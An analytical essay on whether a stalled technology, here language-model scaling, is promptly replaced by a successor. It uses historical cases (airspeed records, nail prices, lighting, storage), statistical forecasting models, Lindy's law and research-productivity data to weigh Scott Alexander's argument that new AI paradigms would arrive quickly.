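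The waits between improvements are still useful for judging whether a driver has stalled. Five years without progress would have been normal for the incandescent lamp but unusual for magnetic storage. A forecaster who knows the usual wait can avoid announcing a stall too early, or mistaking an old technology's renewed improvement for proof that replacements arrive on time.

The dates when new technologies enter a market are more relevant to the expectation. In outdoor lighting, Sood and colleagues date the five technologies to 1879, 1908, 1932, 1965 and 1989, at intervals of 24 to 33 years. But a technology can be introduced long before it takes over. Early LEDs were dim indicator lights, and they didn't begin to replace ordinary lamps in homes until the twenty-first century. Fuel cells date back to 1838 and have never displaced batteries in cars. People who expected a successor to older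 batteries were right, but it was lithium-ion batteries that advanced rapidly in the 2000s, and General Motors lost the more than a billion dollars it had spent on hydrogen fuel cells.

### Four records of replacement

Lighting, data storage, the airspeed record and nails offer enough detail to look at actual replacements.

The airspeed record is the most clearly measured example. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes it as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and was replaced by a better one. A French monoplane reached 204 km/h in 1913, and a German propeller aircraft reached 755 km/h in April 1939, an average gain of about 5% a year. By then propellers had nearly reached their limit, because their blades lose efficiency as the tips approach the speed of sound. Over the next thirty years, the record for piston-engined aircraft rose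 by only about 3%.

Jets took over with little delay. In November 1945, six and a half years after the last great propeller record, a British Gloster Meteor set an official record of 976 km/h, about 8% below the earlier trend extended to that date. The Second World War had interrupted official attempts, so the true delay was probably shorter. This is about the closest historical match to the strong form of the expectation. But engineers had worked on jet engines since around 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in August 1939, four months after that propeller record. As with the transistor and OpenAI's o1, work on the successor was well under way before the old technology had clearly failed.

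The next stall has not ended. In 1976 an American SR-71, whose turbojets worked partly like ramjets at high speed, reached 3,530 km/h, and nobody has beaten that record since. Alexander attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. The X-15 rocket plane had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it doesn't count for the official record because a bomber carried it into the air. So a faster method existed before the stall, but few people wanted to pay for a faster aircraft that could take off by itself. If the record had kept rising after 1976 at its average rate from 1945 to 1976, about 4.3% a year, it would now be nearly 29,000 km/h, slightly faster than a satellite in low orbit.

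Sichel tracks the inflation-adjusted price of a nail of the same size across three production methods. Blacksmiths forged nails by hand until about 1820. American inventors first patented machine-cut nails in the 1770s and 1780s, but the real price fell by only 0.4% a year between 1791 and 1820. It then fell quickly until 1860, stayed roughly flat for two decades, and fell quickly again from 1881 to 1930. The price fell by an average of just over 2% a year across the two fast periods.

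The flat period before 1881 looks like a gap of about twenty years between cut nails and wire nails, which were first patented in the United States in 1877. Wire nails probably explain only part of the recovery. Falling material prices, including the price of steel, took about 1.3 percentage points a year off the price of nails between 1881 and 1930. Better production methods, including wire nails and factories reorganised around electric power, took off another 2.3 points a year. Cheaper materials and better factories might therefore have ended the stall without the wire nail.

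Nail prices stopped falling around 1930 and have since risen. Steel became more expensive, and the basic wire nail has hardly changed since the 1890s. Sichel warns that the figures overstate the rise, because cheap imports pushed American manufacturers into specialised nails, which cost more. If the function is fastening boards rather than making nails, a successor arrived about fifty years after prices stopped falling, when nail guns began to spread in the early 1980s. Sichel estimates that a nail driven by a gun costs 3.6 cents in total, compared with 7.7 cents for one driven by a hammer.

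Lighting and storage fit the idea of a stall less well. Incandescent and gas-discharge lamps improved slowly throughout, so there was no rapid trend for LEDs to restore. Even so, the real cost of light fell by a factor of about 3,400 between 1800 and 1992, an average of a little over 4% a year, according to an estimate by Nordhaus that Sichel cites. That average doesn't show how long people waited between one kind of lamp and the next. In storage, magnetic disks were still improving quickly when optical disks arrived. Hard drive density did grow much more slowly after about 2010, but Sood and colleagues' data end before then.

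The table compares these cases. The storage and lighting rates are long-run averages for each technology, not rates measured just before and after a change.

| Function and measure | Change | Gap | Progress before | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light per watt | Gas-discharge lamps (1932) to LEDs (1965) | Unclear, since older lamps never improved fast | 2% a year | 9% a year |
| Data per square inch | Magnetic (1937) to optical storage (1982) | None, since magnetic storage hadn't stalled | 32% a year | 13% a year |
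| Official airspeed record | Propellers (1939) to jets (1945) | At most 6½ years | 5% a year | 4% a year |
| Official airspeed record | Jets (1976) to nothing | 50 years so far | 4% a year | None |
| Real price of a nail | Cut nails (about 1860) to wire nails (1881) | About 20 years | Fell about 2% a year | Fell about 2% a year |
| Real price of a nail | Wire nails (about 1930) to nothing | Over 90 years so far | Fell about 2% a year | Rose |

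Only the airspeed and nail records contain clear stalls, four in total. In one, a successor came soon enough to keep the trend nearly intact. In another, the successor took about twenty years. The other two stalls have lasted at least half a century. This sample is too small and too accidental to give a success rate for technology in general, but it does show that prompt replacement isn't a law. It also shows that progress in a single function can resume after one stall and not after another, so one success in a field doesn't guarantee the next.

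Money seems to matter as much as ideas. Militaries badly wanted faster aircraft in 1939, but after 1976 few buyers wanted one at any price. AI developers today are more like the militaries of 1939, which is a reason for some optimism about a successor. But demand for faster aircraft also looked permanent for decades before it faded.

### Extrapolating through stalls that nobody explains

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is the most systematic defence of trend-based forecasts. Farmer and Lafond collected the past costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels, transistors, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. From each date in the past, they forecast later costs using only a few years of earlier data and no information about how the technologies work.

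Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost in a given year. Farmer and Lafond assume that

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change, or *drift*, and nₜ is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It treats stalls very differently from a straight line fitted through all the data. With a fitted line, a bad year is a temporary departure, and the forecaster expects the cost to return to the old line. In a random walk the loss is permanent. If a technology stands still for three years and then resumes its usual pace, it stays three years behind.

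The forecast starts from the latest cost and applies the average rate of change over the past m years. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, so the choice of m determines how a stall affects the forecast. Suppose a cost fell by about 10% a year for ten years and then stayed flat for five. A forecaster who uses only the last five years predicts no further progress. One who uses all fifteen predicts a fall of about 6.7% a year, because the same total decline is spread over more years. Farmer and Lafond compared values of m up to 16 and found that longer periods gave smaller errors. Their result supports extrapolating through a stall at a reduced rate, but not assuming that faster progress will later make up for the lost years.

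They also worked out how large the errors should be. Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock and τ the number of years ahead. Measured in units of K, the average squared error should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket comes from shocks that accumulate over the years. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from a short record, because the effect of an error in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K as well. With m = 5, a forecast ten years ahead has an average squared error of 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, so a typical error is about 7.7 times a normal yearly shock. With m = 16, it is about 4.3 times. If yearly shocks are typically 10%, a typical forecast misses the cost by a factor of about 2.2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

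The squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because a bad year tends to be followed by another bad one. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the errors well at horizons up to twenty years. Those errors include the effects of several clear breaks in the data where a trend changed. They judged that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

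The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. Farmer and Lafond calculated a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. Their formula also gives the chance of a shorter stall, with no net progress, when the underlying trend hasn't changed.

| Period | Chance that solar panels get no cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% |
| 5 years | 14% |
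| 10 years | 8% |
| 17 years | 5% |

So five years without progress would be unusual but not extraordinary, and would be weak evidence that the technology had reached its limit. A forecaster who can't find a cause for such a stall has some justification for expecting progress to resume. But if she knows that a physical limit caused it, such as the leaking current that ended rapid gains in clock speed, the random walk model leaves out her most important evidence.

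Forecasts based on production instead of time have the same difficulty. Under *Wright's law*, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. In a follow-up by Lafond and colleagues, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on Wright's law usually missed in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by similar amounts. When one method failed to predict a slowdown, the other generally failed too.

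Farmer and Lafond's data support the expectation less well than they support trend forecasting in general. Each series follows a product, such as polystyrene or the transistor, rather than a function that passes from one product to another. Many series cover only ten to twenty years, too short to contain a gap and recovery like those in nail prices. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 series. Technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks, so the narrow error ranges for industrial chemicals don't apply to something that improves as fast as AI.

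Progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, but only there, and the data at those horizons are thin. Still, this is what one would expect if drivers sometimes stalled and their successors came late.

### Trends that stopped

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period. The 13 included crude oil, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. This filter makes sense for a study of how improving technologies improve, but a forecaster in the past couldn't have applied it, because she didn't yet know which technologies would improve. In the 1960s, for example, nuclear power looked like an obvious candidate for falling costs, but for several decades American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about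 three.

The same kind of selection, known as *survivorship bias*, affects everyday argument much more than it affects this study. People named Moore's law and Kryder's law because the trends were impressive and had lasted. A trend that flattened after eight years rarely gets a name, a chart or a database entry, so someone who asks how named trends fared is mostly considering trends that had already succeeded when they were named.

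A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 80 fields each face a stall, and each has a 50% chance of finding a prompt successor. Forty do, and then face a second stall. Twenty get through that one, and after a third stall ten fields have an unbroken record. A historian who studies only these ten famous fields will count 30 stalls and 30 prompt successors, while the full record contains 140 stalls and 70 successors. Each of the ten still has a 50% chance of getting through its next stall.

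Believers can reasonably reply that fields aren't all alike. Suppose instead that half of the 80 fields find a successor 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. After three stalls, about 29 of the stronger fields will have found a successor every time, and almost certainly none of the weaker ones will. A field that has survived all three is then almost certainly a strong one, with a close to 90% chance of surviving the next. A good record should therefore count for more if fields differ in some lasting way, such as market size or the number of physical routes to the same result, than if the survivors were mostly lucky.

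Doubters are selective too when they cite supersonic airliners and nuclear power, which people remember because they were such large disappointments. Studies of single products can also understate success, since a product's record ends or goes flat when buyers leave it for something better. Screens, for example, kept improving after the cathode ray tube stopped for good.

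## How soon a successor should be expected

In older technologies, the gap between a stalled driver and its successor ranged from a few years to more than half a century. Anyone who expects a short gap in AI needs reasons specific to AI. Scott Alexander offers some in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He argues that even if language models can never reach human-level intelligence, it doesn't follow, as some people conclude, that human-level intelligence is far away.

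Alexander argues that laboratories already have proposals for new methods but won't risk much on them while scaling language models still works. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few confused months trying these proposals until one succeeded. The new method wouldn't need years to scale up, because the data centres to train it already exist. Progress would then resume at the same rate from the level where it stopped.

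The argument holds only if all four steps do: the ideas exist, a stall makes laboratories try them, the computing power suits them, and the new method starts where the old one ended. A forecaster who considers each step 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think there is only about a 41% chance that all four are true.

### Ideas in reserve

Laboratories rarely publish their shelved experiments, so outsiders can't count their untried ideas. The nearest public evidence is the money going into alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* surveys these investments. The table adds Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports its fundraising.

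| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | $3 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models that predict in compressed form | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human examples | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | World models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

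Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants the models at his company, AMI Labs, to predict a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word, so that they can ignore irrelevant detail. A robot running an earlier model of this kind moved objects it had never seen. Ineffable's founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat the leading chess program. He hopes the same method will work far beyond games.

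These are serious efforts, but they are less ready than Alexander's argument requires. Odyssey's chief executive told Transformer that current world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These models need first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Ineffable has no product and probably won't have one for quite some time. The sums raised also partly reflect fashion. In March, AMI Labs' own chief executive predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

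The large laboratories have also begun looking for successors without waiting for a stall. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build models that simulate the world, and OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. This makes it more likely that a successor will be ready when one is needed. But it also means that some of the candidate ideas have probably already been tested at small scale and did not do well enough to justify a larger test.

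A long list of candidates raises the chance of finding a successor more if the candidates can fail independently. Five independent candidates, each with a 10% chance of working within three years, have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. If all five depend on solving the same problem, such as learning from little data, the chance stays close to 10%.

Sutskever doubts that the reserve of ideas is large. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everyone started doing the same thing, as the business news site CTech reported. He considers ideas scarcer than computing power, though he has an interest in saying so because he is raising money to look for new ones. His remark can also be read more hopefully, since a field that has neglected alternatives for five years may have easy discoveries left. But making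 them would usually take longer than adopting a finished proposal.

*Continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release, is a plausible example of an idea that laboratories have set aside for commercial reasons. A commenter on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that developers now replace their models every few months. A company whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each new version. If new versions stopped being much better, continual learning would become more attractive. Another commenter, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, replied that a model trained to imitate text can't be converted into a continual learner afterwards and that developers would have to build one that way from the start.

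This disagreement matters for Alexander's claim that progress would resume where it stopped. Reasoning training could pick up from that point because developers applied it to the best models already available. A method that has to start from the beginning may spend years catching up. Suppose its time horizon starts at one sixty-fourth of the old system's and doubles every three months. It would need six doublings, or 18 months, to catch up, and the overall trend would stay flat until then. The new method avoids this delay only if it catches up before the old one stalls.

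### What a stall does to research money

Alexander expects a stall to make laboratories search harder, but in the two AI winters much of the money left the field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the government then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. The American military also cut its funding. Money returned around 1980, when companies began buying *expert systems*, programs built from hundreds of if-then rules that engineers collected from specialists such as doctors. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and a second winter followed.

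Neural networks, the eventual successor, existed throughout both stalls, but for decades nobody could make them work well enough. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple neural network, in the late 1950s. Transformer recounts that by 1971 researchers had largely abandoned such networks for hand-written rules. Interest revived in the 1980s, but neural networks took over only around 2012, when researchers had large collections of labelled images and graphics processors fast enough to train networks on them.

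A stall today would probably damage research budgets less than the AI winters did. The field then depended largely on government grants and promises, whereas today's developers sell products that would remain just as useful if they stopped improving. Their chips would also survive a fall in investment, and might become cheap enough for outsiders with unfashionable ideas to rent. But investors have valued these companies on the expectation of rapid growth, and would have less reason to pay for the next data centre if that growth ended. Companies working on alternatives are even more exposed. AMI Labs raised its billion dollars without any plans to earn revenue, so it depends on investors remaining patient during the same period in which Alexander's argument depends on its success.

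### Computing power and the lag from idea to use

The shortage of computing power that held back neural networks is the part of this history least likely to repeat. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first great commercial success built on it, in 2022. Alexander accepts that five years is a long lag but says developers spent most of that time scaling up. A successor invented in 2030 could immediately use data centres of the necessary size.

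Scaling explains only part of the delay. By mid-2020 OpenAI had scaled from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to GPT-3, with 175 billion. ChatGPT appeared nearly two and a half years later. In between, OpenAI worked out how to train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark. Reasoning models took about as long, although the chips were available. Google researchers reported in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, and o1-preview followed 32 months later.

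Lags of two or three years are hard to reconcile with only a few months of confusion. But the trend can still continue unbroken if researchers start work on the successor well before the stall, as they did with jet engines, the transistor and o1. Whether it does therefore depends on how far today's alternatives have progressed by the time language models stall, which depends partly on how long language models keep improving.

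Existing data centres may also suit a successor badly. The transformer spread partly because it can process all the words of a training text at once, and graphics processors are good at such parallel work. Earlier language networks had to read one word after another. A successor that had to work in sequence would get much less from the same chips, just as serial programs gained little from extra cores. A system that learns from experience in the physical world faces a related difficulty, because it has to wait for the results of its actions. According to the publication Transformer, Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, far more than a person needs to learn to drive. More chips would help with the simulation but would do little to speed up driving on real roads.

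Skills are a similar but less rigid constraint. Most of the field's engineers have spent their careers improving transformers, and its software is written for transformers. A rival therefore has to beat a method that thousands of people have tuned for years, using tools not yet adapted to it. Laboratories could move their staff quickly once they were convinced, but the trials meant to convince them may make a new method look worse than it is.

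### Lindy's law

Alexander's second argument does not depend on knowing laboratories' plans. It uses *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law after an anecdote about the careers of comedians who gathered at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen.

Let a be the number of years since the last advance, and suppose the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between that advance and the next. The fraction of the interval that has already passed is a / (a + wait), and it is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The wait is at most t years when this fraction is at least a / (a + t), so

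P(wait ≤ t) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

Setting this equal to 1/4 gives t = a/3, and setting it to 1/2 gives t = a. In 2026, the transformer was nine years old, and Alexander counts sixteen years since modern deep learning began.

| Size of advance | a | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
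| As large as deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

The 25% column contains Alexander's main figures. He points out that three to five years is also about how long many people expect human-level AI to take if language models are enough. Someone who believes a new paradigm is necessary therefore can't rule out human-level AI in the next few years.

But the same row of the table gives a 75% chance of waiting more than three years for an advance as large as the transformer. The chance that one arrives within six months is only about 5%. Lindy's law therefore supports Alexander against people who are sure that a successor is distant, but it makes his few months of confusion look unlikely. The strong form of the expectation has to rest on the ideas that laboratories hold in reserve. The law also doesn't imply that an advance is overdue. If none this large arrives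 by 2029, a will be twelve, and the wait for a 25% chance will have grown from three years to four.

In his essay on sigmoids, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the law to the trend in AI capability. He dates the trend from 2019, so a is seven, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, which leaves a 78% chance that it continues. The chance of a transformer-sized advance in that time is 2/(9 + 2), or 18%. These estimates are compatible because existing drivers or a smaller successor may sustain the trend. Confidence that the trend will continue for two years therefore shouldn't be mistaken for confidence that a new paradigm will arrive.

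Alexander describes the law as a claim about how long a process lasts "on average", but his numbers require it to be about the median. In this version the average is infinite. The average wait is the sum, over all future years, of the chance of still waiting:

average wait = ∫₀^∞ a/(a + t) dt

The integrand shrinks too slowly for the total to settle. With a at nine, counting every wait longer than a century as exactly a century gives an average of 22 years. Raising the limit to a thousand years gives 42. As Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains, a rule under which the average further wait equals the age needs a different distribution:

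P(wait ≤ t) = 1 − (a/(a + t))²

This gives a 44% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years instead of 25%, and a 40% chance that the seven-year trend ends within two years instead of 22%. The differences come from reading the same proverb in two ways.

The next landmark can take decades to arrive. Alexander lists none between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years into that interval, Lindy's law would have given a 25% chance of another landmark by 1979 and a 50% chance by 1985. The actual wait was 34 more years. Under Lindy's law, the chance of waiting at least that long was about 21%, so this doesn't refute the rule, but anyone who had counted on a landmark by 1979 would have been badly disappointed.

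The physicist Carlton Caves disputed the derivation itself. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had used the same formula to predict the futures of Broadway plays, nations and the human species, on the principle that an observer shouldn't assume she lives at a special time. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that a thing is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life when somebody observes it, but only until the observer learns its age. After that, her forecast has to depend on what she already believed about how long things of that kind last.

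In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were more than ten years old, and by Gott's rule each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would die before then, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before reaching twice their 1999 age. The rule failed because it ignored what everyone knows about how long dogs live. Caves concludes that the rule should be used only when nobody can identify any relevant timescale.

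Ord gives a derivation that partly meets this objection. Suppose big advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate of k a year, and that every rate between 0 and some maximum K is equally likely at first. For a known k, the chance of waiting longer than T years is e^(−kT). Averaging over the possible rates gives

P(wait > T) = (1 − e^(−KT))/(KT) ≈ 1/(KT) when KT is large

The chance of waiting at least t more years after a years without an advance is then 1/(K(a + t)) divided by 1/(Ka), which is a/(a + t), as before. The rate doesn't change with time, but each year without an advance is more evidence that it is low. This may describe research advances better than it describes the lives of dogs, since an idea doesn't become impossible to find at a certain age.

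The derivation also shows that the law breaks down unless rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible. If a forecaster is certain that at least one big advance arrives per century on average, the infinite average disappears. Ord regards the law as a good starting estimate for someone who knows little else, but adds that further information will generally change the estimate. Alexander also recommends the law only for "conditions of true ignorance". People who follow AI are not that ignorant, since they know how long laboratories take to train a model or build a data centre, what some of the alternatives are, and when earlier landmarks occurred.

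### Which landmarks to count

Caves uses a baseball example to show how further information can change a forecast. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series, so Gott's rule gave them only a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Giving each of the league's 30 clubs an equal chance every year would have raised that to 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One win is little evidence that the second method is better, but that method does use the fact that some club wins almost every year.

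For AI, a forecaster can use all the dates on Alexander's list instead of only the latest. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show how. They adapted Laplace's rule of succession because the ordinary version gives different answers depending on whether one treats a decade as one trial or as ten. Their model assumes that events arrive at a constant unknown rate λ, and it starts from a prior proportional to 1/λ, which gives the same result whether time is measured in days or decades. After n events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is

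P(none) = ∫ e^(−λt) p(λ) dλ = (T/(T + t))ⁿ

Here p(λ) is the forecaster's updated belief about the rate. If the record starts with the first landmark, that landmark shouldn't count towards n, because the forecaster chose the period to include it. Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary event so that the formula also works for very short records. With one event, the formula becomes Lindy's law.

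Alexander's six landmarks date from the 1950s, 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 (chatbots) and 2024 (reasoning). The table dates the first to 1950 and shows the chance of another landmark within two years of 2026.

| Landmarks counted | T | First landmark left out | With one imaginary event added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six since 1950 | 76 years | 12% | 14% |
| The four since 2010 | 16 years | 30% | 38% |
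| The four largest since 1950, without chatbots and reasoning | 76 years | 7% | 10% |
| Deep learning and the transformer only | 16 years | 11% | 21% |

Moving the starting date from 1950 to 2010 raises the estimate from 12% to 30%, or from 14% to 38% with the imaginary event added, and neither date is clearly right. Starting in 2010 inflates the rate, because the date is chosen with the knowledge that a productive period followed. Starting in 1950 means assuming that the small field of the 1970s, short of money and computing power, made discoveries at the same rate as today's.

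The items on the list matter as much as the starting date. Alexander was tracing the ancestry of today's language models, and he left out several advances from the quiet decades. If he had included the popularisation of backpropagation (the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters) in 1986, the convolutional networks of 1989 and the long short-term memory networks of 1997, the full record would contain eight events after the first, and the chance of another within two years would rise from 12% to 19%. A historian who considered chatbots mostly a product design would instead remove them from the list.

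Landmarks are also recognized only in hindsight. In 2018 few people would have put the transformer beside deep learning on such a list, so the next landmark may already exist in a paper that nobody has scaled up. One way to allow for this is to date advances by when they became useful. The transformer would then date from ChatGPT, about four years before the end of 2026, and the chance of another advance within three years under Lindy's law would be 3/(4 + 3), or 43%. For this estimate, the next advance must be in successful use within three years, not merely invented.

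These rules probably overstate the chance of a change larger than any on the list. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the ordinary rule gives an event that has never happened a 50% chance of happening in the first period, which is usually far too high. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their version shares this weakness when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Someone who thinks human-level AI requires a complete departure from neural networks should therefore not use the rate at which researchers have improved neural networks to estimate when that departure will come.

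These counts also fit the expectation about AI poorly because the landmarks since 2010 didn't arrive in response to stalls. Deep learning ended a long disappointment, but the transformer and o1 each appeared before the older method had clearly failed. A forecaster can use the rate of landmarks to estimate how often a potential successor becomes available, but not whether a stall would bring the next one sooner.

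### More researchers, harder ideas and help from AI

All these calculations treat a year of research in 2026 as equivalent to one in 2017. Alexander considers the objection that researchers find the easy ideas first, which would delay the next paradigm. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually offsets this and keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace. He gives no data for either claim, but concludes that Lindy's law is "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

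Growth in the number of researchers could bring a successor much sooner. If AI research effort doubles every three years, the next three years will contain slightly more research than the previous nine. If discoveries also depended only on the amount of research done, the chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years would be 53% instead of 25%.

Discoveries don't depend only on that, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found in every field they examined closely. They define research productivity as

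research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. For computer chips, it takes the growth rate to be the steady doubling of transistor numbers every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while that rate held steady, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its former level, or by 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's research spending give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. In maize breeding, research effort rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yields grew no faster.

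The finding supports Alexander's guess that more researchers can make up for harder ideas, at least in chips. But chip density kept growing at the same pace only because companies increased their research effort for more than forty years. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate would have halved about every ten years. If a stall in AI led investors to cut research budgets, or merely to stop raising them, it would weaken the growth in research effort that had kept progress steady.

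The faster a field moves, the faster its research effort may have to grow. An 18-fold increase in researchers over some 21 doublings of chip density means that each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling of METR's time horizon required the same increase, a doubling time of seven months would need 26% more research effort every year, and METR's more recent estimate of 131 days would need about 45%. These numbers are only illustrative, because a doubling of chip density isn't comparable with a doubling of the time horizon. Still, rapid growth in the number of researchers may be just enough to maintain the pace of progress, without bringing a successor any sooner.

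New paradigms might escape this decline, since a new field should have many easy discoveries left. Bloom and colleagues tested a version of this idea for the whole American economy. They assumed that all growth comes from inventing new kinds of product, as when electric power followed steam, rather than from improving existing ones. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth in the economy had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold. On that assumption, new fields had kept growth going, which is consistent with the weak form of the expectation, but this took steeply increasing research effort. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the test is crude, because figures for an entire economy can hide what happens within each industry.

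AI may add to the supply of researchers. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' easily measured abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own AI. If the search for successors also went twice as fast, three years would be worth six years of searching at the old pace, and Lindy's law would put the chance of a transformer-sized advance at 6/(9 + 6), or 40%. The chance would be 30% at METR's lower estimate of 1.3 times and 50% at its upper estimate of three times.

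The search for a new paradigm may speed up less than the work METR measured. AI does best at work that a computer can check and, as METR found, worse at work that calls for judgement, so it should help most with testing ideas that people already have. If testing is half the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole search goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. AI could help laboratories work through Alexander's stock of untried proposals by letting them test many more at once.

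Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now heads the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that a language model might invent a solution to continual learning even if scaling alone never provides one. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks working outside the current paradigm will be too hard for language models. Others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two. If they are right, a successor could arrive before language models stall. If language models stall first, they will still be able to help with research but will stop getting better at it. The later the stall comes, therefore, the more they should be able to help find a successor.

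## Whether the expectation could be shown to be wrong

Estimates so far of the wait for a large advance range from a few months to several decades. Someone who says only that something will replace language models can accept all of them, and can repeat the claim if nothing has arrived by 2040 or 2060. Because the claim sets no deadline, it can't be shown to be wrong, but it also can't help anyone plan for a particular decade.

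### Claims without a deadline

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper explained why claims like this are so hard to refute. He called sentences such as "there are white ravens" strictly existential statements. One white raven would prove this one, but no number of black ravens could refute it, because nobody can search all of space and time. The reverse is true of "all ravens are black", which a single white raven would refute but no search could prove. Popper counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, so he placed isolated existential statements outside science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example of such a statement.

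Likewise, a new paradigm arriving next year would confirm the weak form of the expectation, but a century without one would not refute it.

A claim that something exists can still become testable if a theory narrows the search. Popper's example was element 72. The periodic table had a place for it, but chemists failed to find it until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of its properties, including a resemblance to zirconium. In 1923 two researchers in Copenhagen reported finding it in zirconium ore. Nobody has a comparable theory of what will follow language models.

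A deadline also makes the claim testable. "A successor will restore the earlier rate within five years of a stall" is false if no successor has done so by then, as happened with the speed of serial programs. The strong form can fail sooner, once the overall trend bends downwards and stays there. But both sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a stall, a successor and a restored rate, or both will claim to have been right when the deadline passes.

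Popper also separated the claim that every event has a cause, which he considered untestable, from the rule that scientists should never stop looking for causes. The weak form of the expectation can likewise be restated as a rule to keep looking for a successor. That rule is good advice for a laboratory, but it is not a prediction about when the search will succeed.

### Ways of saving a failed forecast

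Supporters can keep even a dated forecast from being proved wrong by adjusting its terms afterwards. They can name the successor only after it has appeared, which is easy with a list as long as Kurzweil's twenty or more candidates in *Information Technology Symposium*. A loose definition of "new paradigm" has the same effect. In 2024 people applied the term to reasoning training, but they could have applied it to a better way of filtering data or a new kind of memory if one of those had raised scores that autumn instead. Thousands of researchers publish new methods every year, so some new method will precede almost any improvement.

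Changing the measure can also keep the expectation from being shown wrong, as the history of Moore's law illustrates. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) told a conference of chip engineers that his law had come to cover "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that looked straight on semi-log paper, as steady exponential growth does. He joked that he hesitated to review the law's origins in case he restricted its definition. In a later version of the paper, published in *Understanding Moore's Law*, he noted that people now connected the law with nearly any exponential change in technology. If a law covers whatever is still growing exponentially, it can't be shown wrong as long as something is.

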